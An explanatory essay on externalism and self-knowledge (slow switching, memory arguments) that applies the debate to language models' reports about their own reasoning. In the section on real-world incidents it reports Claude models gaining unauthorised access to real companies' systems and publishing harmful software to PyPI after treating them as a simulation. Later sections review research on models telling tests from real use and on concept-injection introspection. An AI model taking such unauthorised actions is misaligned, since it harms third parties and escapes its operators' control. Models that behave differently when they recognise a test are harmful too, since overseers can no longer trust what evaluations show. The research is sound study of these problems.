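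Oscar's judgment about what he is thinking remains true after a slow switch. On Earth, the thought contained in that judgment is about H2O, and he attributes to himself a thought about H2O. Once his word "water" has come to refer to XYZ on Twin Earth, both the contained thought and the one he attributes to himself are about XYZ. The environment determines the content of both in the same way, so they must match. Boghossian compares such judgments to "I am here now", which a person can know to be true without any evidence about where she is.

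Burge also claims that these judgments are knowledge, justified by the way people make them. Oscar does not first have to know what makes his thought a thought about water. Burge argues that perception works like this too. The University of Notre Dame's course notes *Burge on ‘basic self-knowledge’* (2004) quote a passage in which he calls it a mistake to suppose that people must know what makes perceptual knowledge possible before they can know physical objects by perception. But he thinks such self-knowledge is more secure than perception. A person can mistake the front of a barn for a barn, but Oscar cannot pick out the wrong thought, because he is thinking it in the act of judging.

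Boghossian points out that few judgments have this property. A person can judge that she believes or fears that writing requires concentration when she does not. The judgment guarantees only that she is entertaining the idea. "I just now thought that writing requires concentration" can also be false, however short the interval, because the earlier thought is not part of the present judgment. This is a serious limitation, since knowing what one has just thought is a central example of the self-knowledge philosophers want to explain.

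Burge later described self-verifying judgments as "just a small sub-class" of the self-knowledge for which people have special authority. Kraay (2002), in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*, defends Burge's theory against the charge of inconsistency but thinks it explains very little. The theory explains how a thinker knows the content of a thought, but not how he knows his attitude to it. Oscar can be certain that he is having the thought that water is wet, but the theory does not explain how he knows whether he believes, doubts or hopes that water is wet.

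### Telling a thought from its twin

If people can know even one kind of thought without examining their surroundings, then externalism allows such knowledge. The objection is that Oscar still can't tell whether he is thinking about water or twin water. In 1994 Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens answered it by distinguishing knowledge of a content from comparative knowledge, which lets a thinker tell one content from a similar one. Oscar can know that he is thinking that water is wet without having comparative knowledge of that thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, externalists usually accept that people can't have comparative knowledge of such contents without examining their surroundings. Owens had argued on other grounds that people shouldn't expect to have it.

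Falvey and Owens also considered whether Oscar's belief about his thought tracks the truth, meaning that he would have avoided error if things had been different. If he had been having thoughts about twin water, he could not have falsely believed that he was thinking about water, because his words "I am thinking that water is wet" would have expressed a true belief about twin water. By contrast, someone looking at the front of a barn would still believe that she sees a barn if it were only a facade, and she would be wrong.

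Other compatibilists point out that nobody actually moves people between planets. A driver can know that she is passing a barn even if she could not tell it from a painted front, as long as there are none nearby. By the same standard, people can ordinarily know what they are thinking. Ted Warfield concluded that slow switching shows only that people could lose armchair self-knowledge in unusual circumstances, not that such knowledge is incompatible with externalism.

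Peter Ludlow replied that the circumstances are common. The British call one salad green "chicory" and another "endive", Americans do the reverse, and many people cannot tell the two greens apart. An American who settles in Britain might therefore come to think about a different plant when she uses the word "endive", without noticing. Ludlow suggested that this could happen wherever groups use a word in slightly different ways. For example, philosophers in different circles apply "pragmatism" to different but similar-looking theories.

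Ludlow's example makes switching far less fanciful, but it has limits. Externalists usually hold that a thought's content does not change as soon as a person arrives somewhere new, so a short visit to London might have no effect. Warfield added that if switches were common, this would show only that externalism and armchair self-knowledge are not both true in the actual world, though they could be in some other possible world. Ludlow thought this was damaging enough to the combined view, and he seems right, because most people who ask about self-knowledge want to know about their own. But the emigrant's difficulty concerns only her thoughts about salad, and it would take many more examples to show that people generally do not know what they are thinking.

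Jackman observes in *Deference and Self-Knowledge* that many participants in the dispute accept that self-knowledge would suffer where switching actually occurs. This concession is significant because it means people do not necessarily know the contents of their thoughts, contrary to what Descartes supposed.

### The memory argument

Boghossian has another argument against Burge, and it does not depend on whether people must rule out alternatives. Suppose Oscar is on Earth in 2010 and makes the self-verifying judgment that he is thinking that water is wet. Someone then moves him, and by 2020 he has fully adapted to Twin Earth. In the numbered form that Ludlow gave it, and with these dates filled in, the argument is:

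1. If Oscar has forgotten nothing, then whatever he knew in 2010 he still knows in 2020.
2. Oscar has forgotten nothing.
3. In 2020 Oscar does not know that he was thinking in 2010 that water is wet.
4. So Oscar did not know this in 2010.

Boghossian considers the first premise a platitude about memory. He stipulates the second, because it would be strange if thoughts with wide content were easy to know but hard to remember. The third seems to follow from the story. Oscar cannot make a self-verifying judgment about a past thought, so in 2020 he would have to find out where he was living in 2010. Burge had said that someone who learned of the switches might not know whether yesterday's thought was about water or twater.

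The supposed platitude is doubtful because, as Brueckner noted, people can lose knowledge without forgetting anything. A driver who knows there is a barn nearby may stop knowing it when she enters a district full of barn facades, even with her memory intact. A slow switch might affect Oscar's knowledge in the same way. Brueckner also suggested that Oscar does forget something, because he has lost the concept he needs to describe his old thought correctly. Kraay finds this less convincing. If a botched operation destroyed a patient's memories, people would not say that the patient had merely forgotten them, and losing a concept through a slow switch seems closer to that case.

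Burge rejects the third premise. He holds that memory normally preserves the content of the thought it recalls, because a causal connection links the two. In 2020 Oscar can therefore still remember thinking about water, meaning H2O, and if he knew in 2010 that he was thinking about water, he still knows it now. He could not tell by reflection alone that the remembered thought was about water and not twin water, but what he lacks is again only comparative knowledge.

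For this to work, Oscar must keep his concept of water when he acquires the concept of twin water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Variations on Slow Switching* calls this conceptual addition, as opposed to conceptual replacement. Boghossian assumed replacement for simplicity but remarked that addition was coherent and more interesting. Burge says he always had addition in mind and finds replacement implausible. Kraay quotes Gibbons's remark that contact with a new substance can easily give someone a new concept, but that it is unclear how it could take an old one away.

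Addition raises a problem that Boghossian had already noticed. If Oscar has both concepts and one word for them, something must determine which concept he is using when he thinks "water is wet". The thought would feel the same and have the same effects whichever concept he used. Burge can say that a memory's causal connection to the earlier thought determines its concept, but a new thought has no such connection, and Boghossian saw no simple answer.

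Ludlow thinks that the environment at the time of recall determines what a memory is about, so Oscar's memory in 2020 is about twin water. Oscar has lost his earlier knowledge, but he has forgotten nothing in the sense that nothing has gone wrong in his brain. The first premise is therefore false. An example from Tye gives this view some intuitive support. After the switch, Oscar says that he now drinks only water, whereas years ago he drank water fortified with gin. He seems to be comparing his past and present drinking habits, and the comparison works only if "water" refers to the same liquid throughout.

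On Ludlow's view, however, a switch can make a true memory false. Oscar remembers that as a child he thought water was delicious. After the switch, this becomes a memory of thinking twin water was delicious, which he never did. Ludlow replies that memory has to provide information useful in the present environment. If Oscar once learned that people can drown in water, then on Twin Earth he should believe that they can drown in twin water. Kraay grants that this reply defeats the first premise, but only by giving up genuine memory of the old thoughts.

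Ludlow objects in turn that preserved contents would undermine simple reasoning. On Twin Earth, Oscar might think that water is wet, remember having thought so on Earth, and conclude that he has had the same thought twice. If memory preserves contents, the two thoughts differ, and his inference fails without his noticing. Kraay accepts this and compares Oscar to someone who sees Venus in the morning and again in the evening, under its two old names, and concludes that she has seen two stars.

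Burge's account has lasted better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that support for shifting memories has declined and that Ludlow himself later adopted a different view. But Kraay points out that both sides make empirical claims about memory without scientific evidence, and Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, also complains that they have ignored scientific work on the subject. Boghossian's conclusion is in doubt even without that evidence, because each account of memory, if correct, makes one of his premises false.

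### When the thinker knows about the switches

Sanford Goldberg keeps the central idea and drops the assumptions about memory. Suppose Oscar learns about the switches but does not know which planet he is on now. He thinks, "I am thinking that water is scrumptious." The judgment is still self-verifying, but Oscar now realises that his words might express a thought about either water or twin water, and he cannot tell which. According to Goldberg's principle, someone who recognises more than one relevant interpretation of her own belief, and has no basis for choosing between them, does not know the belief's content.

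Brueckner replies that Oscar still lacks only comparative knowledge. This reply is harder to accept here than in the original story. If a friend asks Oscar what he is thinking about, he can answer only "water", and he knows he doesn't know which liquid the word refers to. His answer is true, but the friend might reasonably say he hasn't told her what she wanted to know.

T. Parent argues that whether someone "knows what" she is thinking depends on the purpose of the question. Oscar's self-verifying judgment is a good answer to a sceptic who challenges him to name one thing he can be certain of, but it doesn't help if he needs to tell the two liquids apart.

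Goldberg doesn't claim that his case makes externalism and armchair self-knowledge incompatible in general. Gary Ebbs has argued that generalising in this way would undermine the argument. A sceptic has to use a premise such as "If I am on Earth, my sentence 'water is scrumptious' expresses the thought that water is scrumptious." If he does not know what his sentences about water express, he does not know what this premise expresses either, and it is hard to see how he could be justified in accepting it. Brueckner has disputed this in a long exchange with Ebbs.

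The main parties agree that Burge's judgments are true on either planet, and generally that such judgments form a narrow class. Most externalists also accept that Oscar cannot distinguish a thought about water from a thought about twin water without evidence from his surroundings, and many accept that this matters once switching is a real possibility. The parties still disagree about whether a self-verifying judgment counts as knowledge when the thinker could not tell its content from the alternative. According to a review of his collected papers, *Content and Justification*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Boghossian later wrote that philosophers still lacked a satisfactory explanation of how people could know their own minds if externalism is true.

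## When does a model misreport what its reasoning was about?

Oscar's judgment that he is thinking about water is true on either planet, but he cannot say which liquid he is thinking about. Similarly, some of a language model's reports about its reasoning stay true whatever the model was reasoning about, while others are at best good guesses. This conclusion comes from applying the philosophers' dispute to models, not from measurement.

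### The live ledger and its copy

Suppose the accounts agent's tool name "ledger" normally leads to the live ledger, but in a few runs it leads to a copy that somebody made for testing. As with the two branches' ledgers, both return the same record for account 4417, so nothing in the agent's text shows which one it used. Let s now stand for everything inside the model and its text, e for the connection between the tool's name and a set of records, and C(s, e) for the content of the reasoning. If externalism is true, and e1 and e2 are the connections to the live ledger and to the copy, then

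C(s, e1) ≠ C(s, e2)

but, given the same random choices, the report has the same words in both.

Whether a model's report about its reasoning is true depends on how much it claims. "I was thinking of the ledger" is a disquotational report, one that states an earlier thought by reusing its words. It is true whether the model was working with the live ledger or a copy, because "the ledger" refers to the same ledger in the report as in the reasoning. The report resembles Burge's self-verifying judgments, but it does not contain the thought it describes, so it could be false if the environment changed between the reasoning and the report.

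"I was using the live ledger, not the copy" claims more. It requires comparative knowledge, the kind that Oscar lacks. Let p be the share of runs in which the tool led to the live ledger, and suppose the agent answers "live" with probability q. Nothing in s differs between the two kinds of run, so q must be the same for both. The agent's answer is then right with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

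This value is linear in q, so it is highest at one end of q's range. Always answering "live" gives p, and always answering "copy" gives 1 − p, so the agent can do no better than max(p, 1 − p).

Suppose that out of 1,000 runs, 950 use the live ledger and 50 use the copy. An agent that always answers "live" is right 95% of the time and wrong in all 50 copy runs. If it answers "copy" at random in 5% of runs, to match the true proportion, it correctly identifies an average of 2.5 copy runs but mislabels 47.5 live ones, so its accuracy falls to 90.5%. If it wrongly assumes that most runs use the copy and always answers "copy", it is right 5% of the time.

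A score of 95% could easily be mistaken for self-knowledge, although the agent has no information about the run it is describing. A fairer test would use 500 runs of each kind, because an agent without that information can't be expected to score above 50%. The agent could also answer that there is a 95% chance it used the live ledger. That answer would be honest and well calibrated, but it would be the same in every run, so it would not help the bookkeeper find the 50 runs that went wrong.

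The agent cannot tell which of the two ledgers supplied the record, whatever theory of meaning is correct. Externalism is needed only to explain why the disquotational report is true each time. An internalist would say that the agent has the same thought in both kinds of run, and someone who denies that models' words refer would say that the thought is about neither ledger, but both can accept that the agent cannot identify the source of the record.

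Many reports also fall outside the argument. Chalmers distinguishes weak externalism, the view that some thoughts depend on relations to the environment, from strong externalism, the view that all thoughts do. He finds the weak version very plausible and the strong version much less so. A thinker might defer to its community about what "two" means, but it does not have to do so to think that two plus two is four. If Chalmers is right, then when the agent reports that it added three invoices and got 4,200, the problem may affect the part about the invoices, which could be copies, but not the part about the addition.

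### Traces of the difference

Real copies are rarely perfect, and any difference that shows up in the input can raise the limit on accuracy. Suppose an out-of-date timestamp appears in 40 of the 50 copy runs and in none of the live ones. An agent that answers "copy" when it sees the old timestamp and "live" otherwise is right in 990 of the 1,000 runs. It gets the other 10 copy runs wrong because their input is identical to what it would see in a live run.

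A weaker trace may not change the agent's best answer. If the old timestamp also appears in 95 of the live runs, then 135 runs have it. In most of those the record came from the live ledger, so "live" is still the better guess. But the chance that the agent used the copy has risen from 5% to about 30%, which would be reason enough for the bookkeeper to check.

The trace must also influence what the model reports. If the agent has the timestamp in its context but ignores it, its answers are no better than if the timestamp were missing. So the limit applies whenever differences in s between the two environments don't affect the report, which is much more common than s being identical. When s is identical, only a record kept outside the model can distinguish the two cases.

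### When the referent changes before the report

Even the report "I was thinking of the ledger" can be false if the environment changes between the reasoning and the report. That depends on whether memory keeps its original content, as Burge holds, or takes its content from the environment at the time of recall, as Ludlow first held. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ludlow later came to regard a memory as an object that extends through time and can have different contents at different stages. These philosophers were writing about people, and this section infers how their views apply to models.

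The overnight redirection from the northern ledger to the southern one is the simplest case. The agent's morning report draws on words that are still in its context. Burge relies on this kind of causal link, so the preservative account fits well. The report is true and is about the northern customer. One night is also probably too short for a slow switch to the southern ledger. But if the agent queries the tool again before answering, it will read the southern record. "I concluded that the account was overdue" would then be about the northern customer and "the ledger still shows no payment" about the southern one, so the second query would not confirm the original conclusion, though it would appear to.

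Ludlow's later view suits notes that are kept for a long time. Suppose an agent has stored the sentence "account 4417 usually pays late" and consults it every week. On this view, the note could be about the northern customer at first and about the southern one months after the redirection, so anyone asking what it is about would have to specify a date.

Software can also summarise a long conversation to save space, which developers call compaction. As long as the summary records where each statement came from, its words can inherit their referents from the original text, as the preservative account suggests. But if the agent consulted both branches' ledgers and the summary refers to each as "the ledger", the phrase has no single earlier content to preserve. Perhaps only the tool's present connection can then give it a referent, so this case favours Ludlow's first account. The agent could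 not tell from the summary alone that the phrase covers two ledgers.

When one model hands work to another, the second model has no memory of the reasoning, like a colleague who has inherited a file. The names in the file can keep their referents in the way Kripke described, so the result again resembles preservation. The shifting account hardly applies, because it concerns a thinker who adapts to a new environment, and the second model has never had any other. If its own "ledger" tool leads to the southern branch, though, its new queries and the inherited text will concern different customers from the start. The second model would also be wrong to use "I" when it reports the first model's reasoning.

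Phrases such as "the latest version" can lead a model to misreport what its reasoning was about, even when the agent's tools have not changed. Suppose a model learned in training how to export invoices from version 8 of an accounting program, which was then the newest. A user with version 9 asks how to do this in the latest version, and the model describes a menu that no longer exists. "The latest version" refers to whichever version is newest when someone uses the phrase, so the answer is about version 9 and is false. Asked later what it had been reasoning about, the model might say "the latest version" without mentioning that all its information came from version 8.

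If training counts as a kind of memory, the preservative account explains the mistake better, because the model stored facts about version 8. Ludlow's first account would turn each of those facts into a belief about version 9. He defends such shifts on the grounds that the new belief is as useful as the old one. But this is true only if the new thing shares the relevant properties of the old, and developers release new versions largely to change those properties. Giving the version number in the report would avoid the problem.

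### Real systems that models took for part of an exercise

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were taking tests in which they had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's machine. The prompt described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models with access. The prompt also did not specify which systems were off limits. In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and added a fourth incident, from January. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs.

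After more than 1,800 actions against its fictional target, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name. Its reasoning described the company's website and users as real, but the model treated the company as part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the site. When Anthropic's researchers paused the transcript at various points and asked whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. It also said 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the system. When asked who had authorised it and whether that covered a real company's systems, it admitted every time that it had no authorisation.

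Of the incidents, this one is closest to the two ledgers, since one name covered two companies and the model moved from one to the other partway through its work. But Opus 4.7 had noticed the relevant difference, and its mistake was about the company's connection to the exercise. So when researchers inserted a record showing that the business had existed for years, the model kept acting against the business about as often as before, in 67% of reruns instead of 69%. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and an explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero.

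Claude Mythos 5 made a different mistake when it published harmful software on PyPI, a public registry from which programmers install packages. Fifteen real systems ran the software. Early in the run, the model reasoned that this would be a real attack, and not acceptable, if the internet were real. It then decided that the registry was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. When security scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

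The internal research model in the third incident spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It assumed that machines near its original target were targets set up for other competitors. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped, but when researchers reran the transcript from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, never described its surroundings as simulated but assumed that the machines it reached belonged to the exercise.

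The models had evidence against these assumptions. Anthropic showed copies of Mythos 5 each tool output from its run separately, without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address the question in the rest.

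This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat. The separate copies had to answer the question, while the original model only had to mention it. The copies also had not seen the prompt's statement that there was no internet access, which was false but still some evidence for a simulation. The figures for the internal research model are more informative because they come from when it was actively debating the question. It counted 31% of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, whereas a separate copy counted 66%.

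The limit of max(p, 1 − p) does not explain these mistakes, because the inputs contained traces of the difference and the models could recognise them in other circumstances. The models behaved much like the agent that always answers "live". Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That conclusion would be correct in nearly all of training but wrong whenever the target is real.

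If externalism applies to models, Mythos 5's reasoning was about the real registry, just as someone who wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's theorem is still talking about Peano. The report "I was uploading to the registry" would then be true, and "I was uploading to a simulated registry" would be false. People supervising the model need to know whether the registry was real or simulated, and they can't tell from the first report.

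It is harder to establish what the models believed. In July Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 believed the registry was part of the simulation. In September Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. One reason was an experiment in which researchers edited the transcript just before the point where the model committed to the upload. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of reruns in which the model said it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still went ahead with the upload about as often as before, in roughly 45% of reruns. It stopped uploading to the real registry only when researchers added an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

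The model's answers also depended on when and how researchers asked. Shortly after it committed to the upload, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 the figure was about 15%. It fell to nearly zero after the software first summarised the context and rose to about 40% after the second summary, although the internet was real throughout. This is a single transcript, and other things changed along with the summaries, but it suggests that summarising the context can alter a model's account of what it is dealing with. The model was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm (27% instead of 13%) if the question came as a private note that the operators would not read.

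Different models also gave different accounts of the same events. Anthropic showed nine models the transcripts from Mythos 5 and the internal research model and asked whether the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5.1 said the systems were real in about 65% and 79% of its answers for the two sets of transcripts, while Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 said so in at most 22%. If a supervisor gives a transcript to a new model and asks what the old one was working on, the answer may therefore depend heavily on which new model is asked.

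Anthropic, which built the models, produced all these figures and used language models to classify most of the answers. It is more confident in the comparisons between conditions than in the absolute rates. It has given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts for an independent investigation.

### Can models tell a test from real use?

A related ability is evaluation awareness, the capacity to tell a test from ordinary use. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to classify them. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test transcript a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and newer models from each commercial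 developer did better than older ones.

Needham and colleagues (2025) had earlier found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. Their best model still did worse than a simple human baseline, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026). These results show that transcripts usually contain traces of their origin and that models can use those traces when asked.

A model can have a good AUROC and still be unable to identify the rare case, because AUROC measures only how well the model ranks cases and does not depend on how common each kind is. The weaker timestamp described above appears in 80% of copy runs and 10% of live ones. An agent that ranked runs by this timestamp would have an AUROC of 0.85, which is within the range Li and colleagues found. Yet its best guess for every run would still be "live", because copies are so rare.

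The answers also depend on the question. On some transcripts, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when Li and colleagues asked about the likely motivation behind the interaction, but chose it at least 89% of the time when they asked where the interaction came from. A question that mentions testing may prompt the model to consider that possibility. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has checked whether models answer honestly.

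Some studies look for the distinction between test prompts and real ones in a model's hidden states instead of asking the model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on the hidden states of six models could separate the two, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that the signals in open models persist when researchers rewrite the prompts, which suggests that such classifiers detect more than the format of test questions. A model may therefore have information about its situation that is missing from its report.

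It is unclear how much recognising a test changes what models do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But *Xeno-Interpretability* cites experiments in which reasoning about being tested made models less likely to act covertly, and removing it made them more likely to. The effect probably depends on the model and the task.

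None of this research directly measures whether a model can tell a real target from a simulated one. A test can involve real systems, as the July incidents showed, and an ordinary user can ask an agent to work in a sandbox. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that some tasks are so unlike a model's normal work that the model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone. But that suspicion doesn't tell the model whether its tools are connected to real systems. Mythos 5 correctly believed it was taking a test, which made it easier for the model to mistake a public registry for part of the test.

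## Can a model name a concept that researchers have placed in its internal state?

Anthropic could show that Mythos 5 was wrong about the registry because people can check whether a registry is real. Usually nobody can check a model's description of its hidden state, because there is no independent record of what the state contained. Concept injection avoids this problem because researchers put a known concept into the hidden state and then ask the model about it.

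### How concept injection works

Suppose the concept is bread.

1. Researchers give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its hidden state at one layer, just before it starts to answer.
2. They do the same with many other words and average the results.
3. They subtract the average from the "bread" state. The difference, v, is the concept vector.
4. In a new conversation that does not mention bread, they add the vector to the hidden state at a chosen layer.
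5. They ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Step 4 can be written as

h' = h + αv,

where h is the hidden state the model computed at that layer, h' is the altered state that the next layer receives, and α is the strength of the injection. If α is too small, the model's answer doesn't change. If it is too large, the model writes about nothing but bread or produces gibberish. Researchers also call this technique steering.

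The prompt is the same with and without the vector, so a consistent difference in how the model begins its answer must come from the hidden state.

This design follows Lindsey's four criteria for introspective awareness. Researchers know which vector they injected, so they can check whether the model's report is accurate, and trials without a vector show whether the report depends on the model's internal state. The model must say that it detects an injected concept before it names the concept, so that it cannot infer the injection from its own words. The yes-or-no question tests the remaining criterion indirectly, because the vector makes the word "bread" more likely but has no obvious connection with "yes".

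### Injected concepts in Claude models

Lindsey tried 50 words on nine Claude models, all older than those in the July incidents. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting and correctly naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the most favourable strength and layer. That layer was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without a vector, the commercially released models never claimed to detect one.

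In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept had influenced its answer. In another trial, the model denied detecting a thought, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of its next sentence, and only then said that it had noticed something odd. This does not meet the criteria, because the model could have noticed the word by reading its own sentence.

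Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected the injection and named the concept. When they injected "algorithms", Opus 4.1 produced a comparison to someone turning on a light in a dark room full of tools. Nothing in the experiment shows that this description corresponds to anything in the model.

Lindsey tested several simpler explanations. The vectors did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Its claims of detection also did not seem to come merely from a tendency to talk about the concept, since it still succeeded in 9 of 50 trials when the prompt let it discuss any concept if it detected nothing. Explaining the experiment to the model did affect the results. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness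 of the concept.

In a different test, he asked the model to say what word came to mind as it read a sentence, but wrote the model's answer himself, such as "bread". He then asked whether it had meant to say that or had said it by accident. Opus 4.1 usually called it an accident. If he added the "bread" vector to the hidden states for the earlier sentence, the model more often said it had meant to say the word and made up a reason. The vector for an unrelated word did not have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the answer. So the model's account of its intention depended partly on hidden states from before the word appeared.

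This result shows that a report can depend on an internal state and still be false. The researcher had written the answer in both conditions, so the model had not chosen it. With the injection, the model arguably did have a thought of bread, but that thought did not produce the answer. Of the four claims, the occurrence claim may therefore be true while the causal claim is false. The injection worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, earlier than in the detection test, which suggests that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of report.

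### Detection without identification

A model passes Lindsey's main test only if it both detects a concept and names it, so his success rate does not show whether the two abilities are connected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured detection and naming separately. They injected 821 concepts, including Lindsey's original 50, into two large models whose weights anyone can download. In Qwen3-235B, they injected each concept at 15 layers and five strengths, for a total of 61,575 injections.

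| Model | Detection, lowest to highest layer average | Correct naming, lowest to highest layer average | False alarms without a vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6% to 53.9% | 1.3% to 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3% to 31.7% | 0.7% to 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

The detection rates exclude incoherent answers. Qwen detected injections best at layer 30 and named the injected concepts best at layer 70, so its two highest figures come from different trials. The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but in only 30 trials, a model with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 10% would still have about a 5% chance of giving none.

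Qwen named the wrong concept in 4,733 cases, and in 3,542 of them (74.8%) its answer was "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen is biased toward the word even without an injection, giving it a probability of 97% when prompted to "name a word". Llama gives it only 0.01%, so the frequency of "apple" among Llama's wrong answers remains unexplained. Both models' wrong answers tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected.

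Lederman and Mahowald infer that models can detect an injected concept without knowing what it is. If a model had some grasp of the concept, its wrong guesses should tend to resemble it, and they do not. However, the grader counted related concepts as correct, which weakens this inference. "Birds" would have been correct for "sparrow", so the guesses marked wrong were almost bound to be unrelated. But even with this generous grading, the rate of correct naming never exceeded 13.9%, so related guesses cannot have been common.

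They also ran three experiments to see whether they could change naming without changing detection to the same degree.

- **Priming.** Before the question, the researchers made the model say the injected word, as in "Bread." Qwen's correct naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection by up to 11.4. Neither model gave false alarms when it had said a word but received no vector. In Llama the largest gains were closer, at 9.3 and 7.8 points.
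- **Stopped steering.** In Qwen, they removed the vector at the end of the question instead of leaving it in place during the answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model mentioned the correct concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later.
- **Timing.** Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into Qwen's answers. Correct names came later, after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words at layer 35. The model often made its claim of detection with its first token.

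The timing result supports their account well. Qwen seems to say yes, and then say "apple" unless the vector has had time to make another word more likely. The stopped-steering result is weaker evidence, because removing the vector made no significant difference to mentions of the concept at layers 20 to 40, which include those where the claims of detection are most credible.

Their controls show why credibility varies by layer. At many layers, a steered Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself, even though the transcript it read gave no evidence that the other model had. In 29% of trials at layer 30 and the highest strength, it claimed to feel that it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent trials it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect an injected thought more often than it made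 any of these absurd claims at the same settings, so the effect is probably real there, but steering clearly makes the model more suggestible.

Lederman and Mahowald first took the gap between a model's reports about itself and its reports about another model as evidence that it has direct access to its own states. They withdrew this interpretation after finding that long prompts produced few claims of detection even when they asked the model about itself. The gap came largely from prompt length. They still think the models have an internal signal that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to an account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson.

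### Evidence that the content survives

Some information about the concept does remain in the model. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange of a conversation, and removed the steering vector before asking the model about the injection. The model could therefore detect the injection only through the intermediate results it had stored for the earlier tokens.

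Given a plain description of the experiment, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. When the researchers added the abstract of Lindsey's study and a document explaining how information from earlier hidden states can reach later tokens, these probabilities rose to 39.9% and 0.8%. Random vectors of the same size raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors, so the model was not just reacting to any disturbance.

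To test for content, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts and asked the model to choose from a numbered list. They shuffled the list between trials, so the vector could not help by making a particular number more likely. They measured the result as mutual information,

I = H(choice) − H(choice | concept),

where H is uncertainty in bits. If choices had nothing to do with the injected concept, I would be 0. If the model always chose correctly, I would be log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The value was 0.61 bits with the plain description, 1.05 with the explanatory document, and 1.66 with the best prompt. Under the best prompt the model chose "programming" correctly 99.9% of the time, but it never identified cats or bread.

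The researchers read these figures from layer 62 of 64, not from the model's written answers. They used the logit lens, which takes the hidden state of an earlier layer and applies the model's final step of choosing a word to it. The information fell sharply in the last two layers. Lederman and Mahowald object that the effects of an injection may persist without the model recognising them as effects of an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this, and note that the information about content was highest where detection was no better than chance.

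The two sets of results are compatible. A hidden state can carry enough information for the model to select "programming" from a list even if its yes-or-no answer depends on a cruder signal. Some critics think this signal responds to any anomaly, including one in the input. The strongest evidence for a closer connection between detection and identification comes from a test of 24 prompts on the 32B model. Prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification, with a correlation of 0.68, but two larger models showed no significant correlation.

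A model may detect some concepts more easily than others even if it can't identify them, just as a smoke alarm may respond sooner to burning oil than to burning paper without indicating which is on fire. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice".

### What happens inside the model

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey (2026), studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. They found two groups of features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular things. "Gate" features favour the answer "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in earlier layers each respond weakly to certain kinds of change in the hidden state, and together they suppress the gates. When an injection suppresses the gates enough, the model can answer "Yes".

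To test this, the researchers injected concepts but reset the most important gates to the values they would have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They then made the model begin its answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", so it only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates lowered correct naming much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming therefore relies largely on other parts of the model, as the content-blind account predicts.

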